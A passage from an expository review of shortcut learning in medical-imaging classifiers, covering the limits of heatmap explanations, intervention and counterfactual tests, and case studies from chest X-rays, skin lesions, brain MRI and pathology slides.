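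Seven radiologists reacted in the opposite way in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a paper on a muscle disease. They complained that the heatmaps were "very broad and generic" and highlighted the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Distrust is safer than trusting a false diagnosis, but vague heatmaps would also make radiologists distrust a sound model.

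Bad explanations can also do harm outside medicine. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants saw a model's predictions with different kinds of heatmap and had to work out how it behaved. In one task, the model was biased so that it told huskies from wolves for the wrong reason. Participants were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative heatmaps than with none.

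### Heatmaps that highlight whatever stands out

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the kind of discovery that made heatmaps popular with auditors. The researchers trained convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped predict the animal. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help distinguish them. In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

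The networks from the first condition did learn the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same association but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks from the second condition scored about 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

If heatmaps reflected this difference, the watermark should have been brighter for the first group of networks. Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without a watermark, using five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two variants of LRP. A watermarked area typically received about twice the average attribution, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue or useless during training explained 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from the networks trained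 without watermarks.

When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, the networks classified the pictures about equally well. But Gradient SHAP, a method related to Integrated Gradients, and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark's area less attribution with the watermark than without it. With the original encoding, a bright mark gets a high score partly because its pixel values are high. This is the reverse of the problem with black ink, which these methods can miss because its pixel values are zero.

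The study makes heatmaps look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers took absolute values, which discards the sign that shows whether a watermark counts for "dog" or against it. A network trained with a useless watermark may also have to process it to detect the animal underneath, so some attribution to the watermark would be accurate. But many auditors read heatmaps this way, looking for bright areas with the software's default settings, and these results suggest they would often report a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

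Other experiments did find attributions that follow a model's reliance on a shortcut:

- *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes networks that classify small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a patch on some of the dogs in training. The more dogs had the patch, the more often the networks misclassified ships with the same patch, and the more of the strongest attribution fell inside it.
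- *ViG-Bias* (2024) reports a similar result for a classifier of hair colour. Where the label conflicted with the known bias, Grad-CAM overlapped significantly more with the face, which was the spurious region, than with the hair.
- In *Hide and Seek* (2026), the attribution to real concepts fell along with accuracy on clean images as a network came to rely on an inserted shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This was the paper's own method, and none of the three variants of a rival method did so consistently.

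Whether a heatmap highlights the shortcut seems to depend on the method, the artifact and how strongly the model relies on it. Comparing heatmaps across models is more informative than looking at a single one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution and using a statistical test to compare several models' rankings over a whole dataset. If a watermark is as bright for a model that can't have learned the shortcut as it is for the model under audit, its brightness is not evidence that the audited model uses the shortcut.

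Clark and colleagues also question the field's best-known success, the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a source tag. The heatmaps are indeed weaker evidence than they seemed in 2019. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifier by removing and inserting the tag, and the results of those tests don't depend on any attribution method.

### The intervention test

An intervention test changes a suspected feature and measures the change in the model's output. Auditors can remove the feature, insert it, or have a generative model produce a version of the input in which it is different. (Chemists do the same by altering part of a molecule.) Each time, they also need a control change that disturbs the image in the same way but doesn't involve the feature. The effect of the feature is the difference between the two:

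effect = average of [*f*(image with the feature changed) − *f*(image with the control change)]

In an invented example, a model is trained to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. In its training data, plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles, and some heatmaps highlight the plasters. The auditors take 200 photographs of melanomas without a plaster and make two altered copies of each, one with a plaster pasted beside the melanoma and one with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place.

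| Version | Melanomas found (of 200) | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 170 | – |
| With a neutral patch | 164 | 6 |
| With a plaster | 90 | 80 |

Pasting the plaster into the pictures loses 80 detections, while pasting in the neutral patch loses 6, which is the effect of pasting in anything. The remaining 74 lost detections out of 200, or 37 percentage points, are due to the plaster's content.

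To calculate the margin of error, the auditors need to know how many melanomas the model found only with the neutral patch (*b*) and how many only with the plaster (*c*). With *n* images, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If *b* is 76 and *c* is 2, this gives 3.6 percentage points, so the 37-point effect has a margin of about 7 points either way.

Of the 170 melanomas this model had detected, it now classifies at least 80 (47%) as harmless. That puts it between the limits Adebayo and colleagues used, 85% for a "spurious" model and 10% for a "normal" one, so their results don't show how visible the plaster would be in this model's explanations. Many real models probably also fall between these limits, since they use a shortcut together with valid features.

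The auditors should repeat the test on images of harmless moles. If the model uses a plaster as evidence that a mole is harmless, pasting one into these images should make it classify fewer of them as melanomas. If it instead makes more mistakes on both melanomas and harmless moles, the plaster is only disrupting its predictions.

Testing both removal and insertion is useful because the results can differ. Removal shows whether a prediction needs the feature. If an X-ray has two text labels and either is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, but inserting one into an X-ray that has none would reveal the shortcut. Insertion can also miss a shortcut if the inserted copy lacks the property the model responds to. The networks of Pahde and colleagues, for instance, responded only to the inner edge of the microscope circle, so a pasted circle with a soft edge might have had no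 effect. To test for a plaster shortcut, auditors should therefore insert several real plasters cut from the training images rather than draw one.

Some interventions change the network's internal activations instead of the image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) first maps the regions where a trained vision model seems to rely on shortcuts, then alters those regions inside the model to see whether its performance changes. This avoids the need for a convincing image edit, but the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces.

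### Generating counterfactuals

Removal and insertion require a suspect. A search for counterfactuals does not, so auditors can also use it to find shortcuts. The software looks for an image *x*′ that is as close as possible to the original *x* but receives a different label *t*:

*x*′ = the image that minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) + λ ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*)

Here *d* is the distance between the images, ℓ is a penalty that is small when the model's prediction is *t*, and λ sets how much weight the prediction gets. If the software can change every pixel freely, it usually finds a faint, meaningless noise pattern that changes the prediction. To avoid this, it searches only among the realistic images that a generative model can produce.

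The auditors then compare *x*′ with *x*. If the search repeatedly turns "melanoma" into "harmless" by adding a coloured patch at the edge of the picture, they have found the plaster without looking for it. Unlike heatmaps, counterfactuals can also show which property of a region matters. For instance, if only the colour of a lesion has changed, then its colour matters to the prediction.

More recent generators can edit images according to written instructions, so auditors can use them to test a specific suspected shortcut. *RoentMod* presents such edits as an alternative to heatmaps, which experts have to review in large numbers before they notice a shortcut. The edited images can later be used as training data to correct the model.

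### What can spoil the test

As with the masked X-rays, an edit can change the output simply because it looks unnatural. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for a test that starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in order of their attribution. A control patch corrects for this only if it looks about as unnatural as the edit. If a plaster has a sharp outline and the neutral patch has a soft one, the outline could also contribute to any difference in output.

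Several controls are better than one. For example, the auditors could shuffle the plaster's pixels, which keeps its colours but destroys its texture. If the model loses nearly as many detections with the shuffled plaster as with the intact one, it is probably responding to colour. They could also run the test on a model trained on images without plasters, which should lose few detections with either version.

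If a pasted plaster covers part of a melanoma, the model loses valid evidence as well. A neutral patch in the same position covers the same part, so the comparison is still fair, but the test is less informative about ordinary photographs in which the plaster lies beside the lesion. Removing a feature that overlaps the lesion is harder, because software has to fill in the skin underneath. When it erases ink that crosses the border of a mole, the border it generates may be smoother than the real one. Irregular borders are a sign of melanoma, so the model's score could then fall for a valid reason. It is safer to insert ink into unmarked images, or to photograph the same mole before and after someone marks it.

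A tint or a blur covers the whole image, so no patch can serve as a control. For a tint, the auditors can instead use an equal colour shift in another direction as the control. If a shift towards the blue of one clinic's camera changes many predictions and an equal shift towards green changes few, the model probably uses the camera's tint. The blur in the study by Adebayo and colleagues is easy to test this way, although the explanation methods could not detect it.

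Generators can spoil the test by changing more than the suspected feature. Suppose a generator was trained on X-rays in which most patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain. As a result, it may also remove the air around the lung when auditors use it to remove the drain. The classifier's score for pneumothorax would then fall even if the classifier had never used the drain.

To guard against this, the auditors can leave all pixels outside the area of the drain unchanged. They can also ask a radiologist who doesn't know which images were edited whether the pneumothorax is still there. As a control, they can have the generator reproduce the image without requesting a change, since this alone may smooth the texture and alter the prediction. If a counterfactual still differs from the original in two ways, they can make two more images, each with only one of the changes, and compare the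 effects.

An auditor with both an explanation and a sound intervention test can combine them as follows. A "clear effect" is much larger than the control's and moves predictions towards the label associated with the feature.

| Explanation | Intervention | What the auditors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the feature | Clear effect | The model uses the feature. People who know the task must decide whether it is a valid reason. |
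| Highlights the feature | No clear effect | Probably a false alarm. Before dismissing it, try both removal and insertion, in case a second cue does the same job. |
| Does not highlight the feature | Clear effect | The model uses the feature and the explanation missed it. Don't rely on this method to check a corrected model. |
| Does not highlight the feature | No clear effect | No evidence that the model uses this feature in the form tested. Other features remain open. |
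| Either | The control changes the output about as much as the feature does | The test can't separate the feature from the disturbance. Make a better edit or a better control. |
| Highlights the feature | Not possible | A suspicion only. Compare the heatmaps with those of a model that can't have learned the shortcut, or collect cases in which the feature and the label disagree. |

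## Chest X-rays and skin images

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays also work at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Their 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together could therefore greatly reduce its error just by recognising which hospital an image came from.

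The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. They then divided X-rays into a 7 × 7 grid and calculated how strongly each cell indicated the NIH. The resulting heatmaps illustrated influential features such as the laterality marker, a letter that radiographers place beside the body to mark the left or right side. These heatmaps explain the network that identifies the hospital, so they can't show what the pneumonia networks used.

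The pneumonia networks had the following AUCs:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two sources separately. This is possible because the AUC is calculated from pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. At these rates of pneumonia, roughly 73% of the pairs in the combined set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network that recognises only the hospital gets all of these pairs right. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

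Zech and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by changing the training data instead of the images. They assembled groups of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on the Indiana data as on its own test data. When the rate was about ten times as high at one hospital, the network scored higher on its own test data but not on the Indiana data.

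The pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but this was still the highest of the three networks there. So the shortcut may have made the test score misleading without making the network worse than the alternatives. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way and the ranking is uncertain.

### COVID-19 detectors

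Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected people, so they often combined a few positive images with a large, older collection of negative ones. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most published models took their negative images from a collection of children aged 1 to 5. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could classify nearly every image correctly by telling children from adults.

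*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced a common version of this design. The 408 positive images came from a public GitHub collection, mostly of figures from scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, so every systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The networks performed well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

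Before attributing the drop to shortcuts, the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's size was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected might have had normal lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had described as showing COVID-19.

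The researchers then used two explanation methods, heatmaps and generative adversarial networks. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted laterality markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers trained the networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

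A generator trained in this way can learn differences between the two collections that the classifier doesn't use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the features by hand. They swapped laterality markers between positive and negative images and, for comparison, swapped random patches of the same size. Markers typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and markers typical of the negative images lowered them, both by more than the random patches would explain. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

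When the researchers used more similar sources, training networks on positive and negative images that both came from the Valencia region, performance was again high on held-out images and low on images from elsewhere. Even a good score at a new hospital would not have ruled out spurious features. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on position could keep part of its score.

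*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* avoided large age differences and cropped the X-rays to the lungs, but its networks still learned cues specific to the data source. It suggests these cues may have arisen because patients with severe disease were X-rayed lying down, or because a hospital used one particular machine only on its COVID-19 ward.

### Two heatmap methods, two impressions

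Later researchers had better data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 hospital centres in a British database. They tested them on other images from that database, on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds and on 852 from Granada in Spain. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90, but at Leeds the ten models' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The best model scored 0.75 on the British database, 0.78 at Leeds and 0.71 in Granada.

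The researchers suspected that these models might still rely on shortcuts, so they made two kinds of heatmap for X-rays that the best model had correctly identified as COVID-19. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which on its own might have suggested that the model relied mostly on anatomy. Heatmaps made by backpropagating gradients highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted infusion ports, and annotations on the image.

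The difference in resolution could explain this disagreement, because Grad-CAM's cells are too large to show a thin wire across the lung. But the finer maps may also exaggerate the importance of the devices. According to the methods section, they were made with guided backpropagation, which gave many false alarms in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, probably because it traces sharp edges, and wires and letters have very sharp ones. Inserting wires into X-rays that had none would have helped settle the question, but Harkness and colleagues did not report such a test.

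The researchers retrained their three best models on X-rays cropped to the area around the lungs. Performance at Leeds fell slightly, with the best model's AUC dropping from 0.78 to 0.77. They think the models lost shortcuts such as annotations outside the chest. Devices inside the chest remained visible, and the heatmaps still highlighted them. Cropping may also have removed useful information, because the best model's error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 40% to 51%.

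There is somewhat better evidence that the model relied on the direction of the X-ray beam. Radiographers usually send the beam through the patient from back to front, but reverse it for patients too ill to get into position. In the training data, 83% of positive images and 65% of negative ones used the reversed direction, which also changes how the heart looks. At Leeds, the best model gave more false alarms on these images. Some might have come from other diseases in sicker patients, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the beam.

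The two countries defined a positive case differently, so the lower score in Granada does not isolate the shortcut's effect. The British label covered X-rays taken from 28 days before a positive test to 14 days after it, or from 14 days before to 28 days after (the paper's description is ambiguous). The Spanish label covered only X-rays taken within 24 hours of a positive test.

### Explaining why two X-rays seem similar

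Developers now often start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection, and add a small classifier of their own. The foundation model turns each image *x* into a list of numbers Φ(*x*), called its representation. If this representation emphasises a spurious feature, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem. But a foundation model has no diagnosis to explain, so auditors can explain the similarity of two images instead:

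*y* = Σₖ Φₖ(*x*) Φₖ(*x*′)

An ordinary heatmap could show that some text in one X-ray contributes to the similarity, but not what it matches in the other X-ray. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, gives a score to each pair of features, one from each image:

*R*(*i*, *i*′) = Σₖ *r*ₖᵢ(*x*) *r*ₖᵢ′(*x*′)

Here *r*ₖᵢ(*x*) is the relevance that LRP gives to pixel *i* of image *x* when it explains unit *k* of the representation. The software runs LRP once for each unit and each image, multiplies the results and adds up the products.

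Suppose a representation has two units, and LRP divides their activations between a text label and the lungs as follows:

| Unit | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (text 3, lungs 0) | 2 (text 2, lungs 0) |
| 2 | 2 (text 0, lungs 2) | 2 (text 1, lungs 1) |

The similarity is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. The text label in A paired with the text label in B contributes 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the lungs in A paired with the lungs in B contribute 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The remaining 2 comes from the lungs in A paired with the text in B. Most of the similarity therefore comes from the text.

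Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so the software adds up the scores over patches and draws lines between the patches that contribute most.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, whose final version appeared as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They used NIH images and the same GitHub collection as DeGrave and colleagues, who had taken only its positive images; Kauffmann and colleagues also included 193 negative ones. PubMedCLIP correctly represented X-rays from people with COVID-19 as similar, but for the wrong reason, since the lines BiLRP drew between pairs of these X-rays mostly connected text-like annotations, not the lungs.

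The researchers then trained a simple classifier for COVID-19 on PubMedCLIP's representation. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, which hid a large difference between the sources:

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Healthy or other patients wrongly classified as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| From GitHub | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier made no mistakes on the NIH images, all of which were negative. LRP heatmaps suggest that it did much worse on the negative images from GitHub because it had learned to treat annotations in the upper right corner, where the NIH images had them, as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub images had different annotations, so the classifier often labeled them positive. However, the 40% figure comes from only 25 negative images and has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

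Kauffmann and colleagues do not report adding or removing text on the X-rays, but they did run a similar test on CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was made. CLIP's developers trained it to match images with texts from the internet, and words visible in an image often help with that task. When the researchers added a logo to every photograph in a truck-recognition test, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the few internal feature maps that responded most to text brought it back to 85.0%. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP.

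The researchers could calculate the 40% only because they knew where each X-ray came from. BiLRP does not require that information, but someone still has to choose which pairs of images to explain, and the lines for a few pairs don't show how often text dominates across a whole collection.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Some photographs of skin lesions include a coloured patch as a colour reference. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, used 21,804 photographs from the ISIC archive. The patches appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues wanted to measure how much a standard network relied on the patches. They didn't need heatmaps to identify this feature because earlier researchers had already found that classifiers use it.

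They used a generative model to replace patches with artificial skin, and they pasted real patches into images of malignant lesions. They discarded 131 of the 492 malignant test images because the pasted patch covered part of the lesion. They also trained a second network on data in which artificial skin had replaced all the patches. The table gives the share of lesions that each network classified correctly:

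| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Removing the patches had a moderate effect on the original network, which still recognised most of the benign lesions. Inserting them had a much larger effect, reducing the number of malignant lesions the network found from about 320 of 361 to 69. Filling the same areas with artificial skin changed the predictions much less, so the patches themselves caused the drop, rather than the loss of what they covered.

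The retrained network's training images contained no patches, but inserting one still made it miss about a third of the malignant lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar patches made its predictions unreliable. Unfamiliarity can't explain the original network's mistakes, because its training images contained thousands of patches. But the result shows that a network can respond strongly to an artifact without having learned a shortcut from it, as in the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues.

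Retraining changed performance on the full test set only slightly. Sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 86.8%, while specificity, the share of benign lesions classified as benign, rose from 75.0% to 77.5%. These specificities overstate how well both networks would perform in a clinic without colour patches, where they would misclassify over 40% of the benign lesions.

Surprisingly, the retrained network recognised 99.3% of the benign lesions whose patches had been removed but only 58.6% of those that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest this is because patches tend to appear beside lesions that are more obviously benign. The photographs that had patches might also share another cue, such as a camera or clinic, that the retrained network learned to use instead.

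The artificial skin could also be a cue. To check, the researchers used it to fill random areas of images without patches, and saw little evidence that it was. But the retrained network's sensitivity fell by 7.5 percentage points in this test, compared with 3.2 for the original network, so the retrained network may have learned a weak association between artificial skin and benign lesions. In a few images, the filling covered a ruler and the predicted probability of cancer dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, so they may also have been a cue.

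### Obstacles in radiology and dermatology

Developers pool images from different sources because any one hospital may have few cases of a disease. Auditors can reduce the resulting confusion between source and disease by calculating accuracy within each source, as Zech and colleagues did, but this requires positive and negative cases from every source. Kauffmann and colleagues could measure false alarms on the GitHub images only because they had included that collection's negative cases. Even a few dozen such images are worth collecting before training.

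Medical devices are harder to deal with because they carry real information about the patient. As with chest drains, whether a breathing tube is a valid clue depends on what the model is for, so auditors have to know when in a patient's care the hospital will use it.

Tubes and wires lie over the lungs, and hair and ink can lie over a skin lesion, so auditors can't crop them out without losing part of the lungs or lesion. Auditors can instead insert these objects into images, but they then have to discard or separately analyse the images in which an inserted object hides signs of disease. In the study by Nauta and colleagues, these were over a quarter of the malignant images.

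Many of these judgements require medical training, and reading heatmaps one by one takes an expert a lot of time. An insertion test produces a single number for a whole dataset, so the expert only needs to check whether the edits look right and whether the feature is a valid reason for the diagnosis. But to run the test, the auditors must be able to isolate the suspected feature in the image.

A hospital that buys a commercial model may receive only its outputs, in which case it can't use LRP, BiLRP or Grad-CAM, or retrain the model on balanced data. It can still swap laterality markers, insert patches or cover parts of the image. If the model returns only "disease" or "no disease" instead of a probability, the hospital can count how many answers change, but it will miss any effect too small to change an answer. It can partly make up for this by testing more images that are likely to score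 near the threshold, such as those with mild or early disease.

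## Brain scans and tissue slides

In brain scans and tissue slides, the spurious feature may be a slightly shifted edge or a faint tint. People can miss such a feature even when they know it is there, whereas a dermatologist who overlooks a ruler in a photograph will see it once someone points it out. Researchers have therefore learned more from altering the scans and slides and training new networks on them than from reading heatmaps alone.

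### The edge that skull-stripping leaves

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional image of the head, made up of small cubes called voxels. Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often run skull-stripping software, which estimates where the brain ends and turns every voxel outside it black. This removes irrelevant tissue such as the scalp, but it also creates a sharp edge around the brain, and the position of that edge depends on the software.

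Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested what networks learn from brain MRI scans. From ADNI, a public collection used in many Alzheimer's studies, they took 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They never put scans of the same person in both the training and test sets.

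One supposed sign of the disease is a change in the texture and contrast of the brain's grey and white matter. To remove this information, the researchers made every voxel above a brightness threshold white and every other voxel black. They applied three thresholds to the scans with and without skull-stripping, which gave six black-and-white versions of the data in addition to the two greyscale ones. The lowest threshold keeps nearly all the tissue, so a skull-stripped brain looks like little more than a silhouette. Higher thresholds also show inner structures such as the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities that enlarge as the brain shrinks.

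They trained a small convolutional network up to 30 times on each version, varying the data split and the starting weights. They also tested the networks on scans from Austria. These are the average accuracies:

| Version of the scans | ADNI | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| With skull, greyscale | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| With skull, low threshold | about 63% | 52.5% |
| With skull, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |
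| With skull, high threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Stripped, greyscale | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Stripped, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Stripped, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Stripped, high threshold | 81.6% | about 68% |

On ADNI, skull-stripped images gave nearly the same accuracy in black and white as in greyscale, so a network does not need grey-matter texture to reach about 80%. The black-and-white stripped images also gave better results than greyscale scans with the skull. This may be partly because Tinauer and colleagues chose the network's size to suit the stripped greyscale images.

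These accuracies come from separately trained networks, so they don't show whether the network that could have used texture did so. Tinauer and colleagues also computed heatmaps with LRP and averaged them for each version of the scans. For the stripped greyscale scans, most of the relevance was at the edge of the brain. These heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.58 with those for the silhouettes, but only 0.13 with those for greyscale scans with the skull. So the network probably relied on the outline even when it could have used texture. However, some of the similarity arises because LRP gives black voxels no relevance and both stripped versions are black outside the brain.

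The researchers also clustered the heatmaps with SpRAy. The clustering did not isolate the edge as a separate strategy, presumably because every stripped scan has one. The clusters corresponded to patients and healthy people only when the scans included the skull and the researchers used the high threshold. The heatmaps in one of those clusters also highlighted parts of the skull, which the researchers had not expected to matter for Alzheimer's disease.

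Whether the outline is a spurious feature is debatable. The brain does shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors use its volume as a sign, so a network that measures shape may be measuring an effect of the disease. But any part of the outline that comes from the software would be spurious. For instance, if the software cuts a little deeper on one type of scan, healthy brains in those scans will look smaller than they are.

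The Austrian results fit this worry but don't prove it. Skull-stripping improved the accuracy of the greyscale networks by 10.5 percentage points on ADNI but by only 0.6 points on the Austrian scans. Tinauer and colleagues found that measured brain volumes differed systematically between the two collections after stripping, and suggest that this contributed to the drop. But accuracy for the middle threshold fell from 72.7% to 51.9% with the skull still in place, so something else must also have changed. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from two different studies, so source and disease coincide, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

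A more direct test would be to skull-strip the same scans with a second program, or move the edge inwards by one voxel, and measure how the trained network's predictions change. Tinauer and colleagues report no such test.

*An unexpected confounder*, a conference paper on classifying brain scans from different databases, recommends deformable registration and reports that it removed the confounding effect of brain shape. In this step, software bends each brain until its outline matches a common template. Tinauer and colleagues also bent their scans to fit a template, but their networks still used the outline. They note that registration does not fully correct for shrinkage, which varies between regions of the brain, so auditors should check again after registration whether a model uses the outline.

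### Chosen slices, scanners and sites

People can introduce a spurious feature before any software runs. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, studied a public collection of two-dimensional slices from brain scans. Their model classified the tumours with high accuracy without any information about the tumours themselves. They propose that the radiologists introduced the spurious feature when they selected the slices.

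Suppose one type of tumour usually grows at the base of the brain and another near the top. A radiologist who picks the slice that shows each tumour best will pick low slices for the first type and high slices for the second. The eyes are visible in many low slices but no high ones, so a model could tell the two types apart by whether the eyes are visible. In a hospital, the model would get the whole scan or a slice chosen without regard to the diagnosis, so this clue would be gone. Wallis and Buvat write that no other paper using the collection had mentioned the bias.

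Scans contain traces of the scanner that produced them, because manufacturers and hospitals use different hardware and settings. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The AUC of models that predict cancer aggressiveness fell by 0.05 on average when the models were tested on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol than the one they had trained on.

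This becomes a shortcut if scanner and diagnosis are associated, which can happen even in a carefully planned collection. Tinauer and colleagues list the 3,269 ADNI scans from which they selected theirs. One site contributed 40 scans, all of patients, and another contributed 80, all of healthy people. Overall, about one scan in eight came from a site with only one of the two groups. The researchers matched patients and healthy people by age and sex, but not by site, so their networks might also have learned something about the sites.

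A scanner's contrast, like a tint, affects the whole image, so a patch can't cover it. To test attributes of this kind, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues, in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, generate counterfactual images without the attribute and measure how much worse the classifier does. When they removed the patient's sex, performance changed by only 0.004, so they concluded that the classifier had not used sex as a shortcut.

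### How a tissue slide identifies its hospital

To examine a tumour under the microscope, a laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it into very thin sections and stains them. The most common stains, haematoxylin and eosin, turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner then makes a digital image of the glass slide.

Each step in preparing and scanning a tissue slide varies between hospitals. Longer staining makes the colours darker, thicker sections contain more overlapping cells, and scanners differ in colour and sharpness. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocols as sources of these differences. Pathologists learn to ignore them, but a network can use them to identify the hospital a slide came from.

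As with the pneumonia networks, recognising the hospital helps a model predict if patients differ between hospitals. A specialist centre may receive the most advanced cancers, and treatments also differ, so the chance that a cancer returns can depend on the hospital. Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients, and the cancer returns in 40% of patients at the first and 20% at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.62 on the combined data but 0.5 within each hospital.

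A heatmap of the whole slide would not reveal that a model relies on the hospital's tint. For example, a model might divide a slide into four patches, score each one and average the scores. If the tint adds 0.3 to every patch and a tumour adds 0.8 to one of them, the patch scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.1. The slide's score is 0.5, of which 0.3, or 60%, comes from the tint. Software often rescales a heatmap so that the lowest score is dark and the highest is bright. Only the patch with the tumour would then be bright, and the model would appear to rely on the tumour alone. On a fixed colour scale, the tint would brighten every patch equally, and a reader could easily mistake this for background.

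Explanations are more useful for artifacts that occupy only part of a slide. ProtoMIL, a 2025 method that *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes as its precursor, lets experts see the visual patterns a slide classifier uses. If they recognise a pattern as ink or a staining fault, they can switch it off, so the classifier has to use the others. This depends on somebody recognising the pattern, and a slight difference in tint is much harder to recognise.

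### Foundation models still encode the hospital

Like PubMedCLIP for X-rays, a pathology foundation model provides representations that developers can use to build their own classifiers. Its makers train it on a very large number of slide patches, usually without diagnoses. Pathology papers call a patch's representation its embedding, and the embedding can include the hospital's signature.

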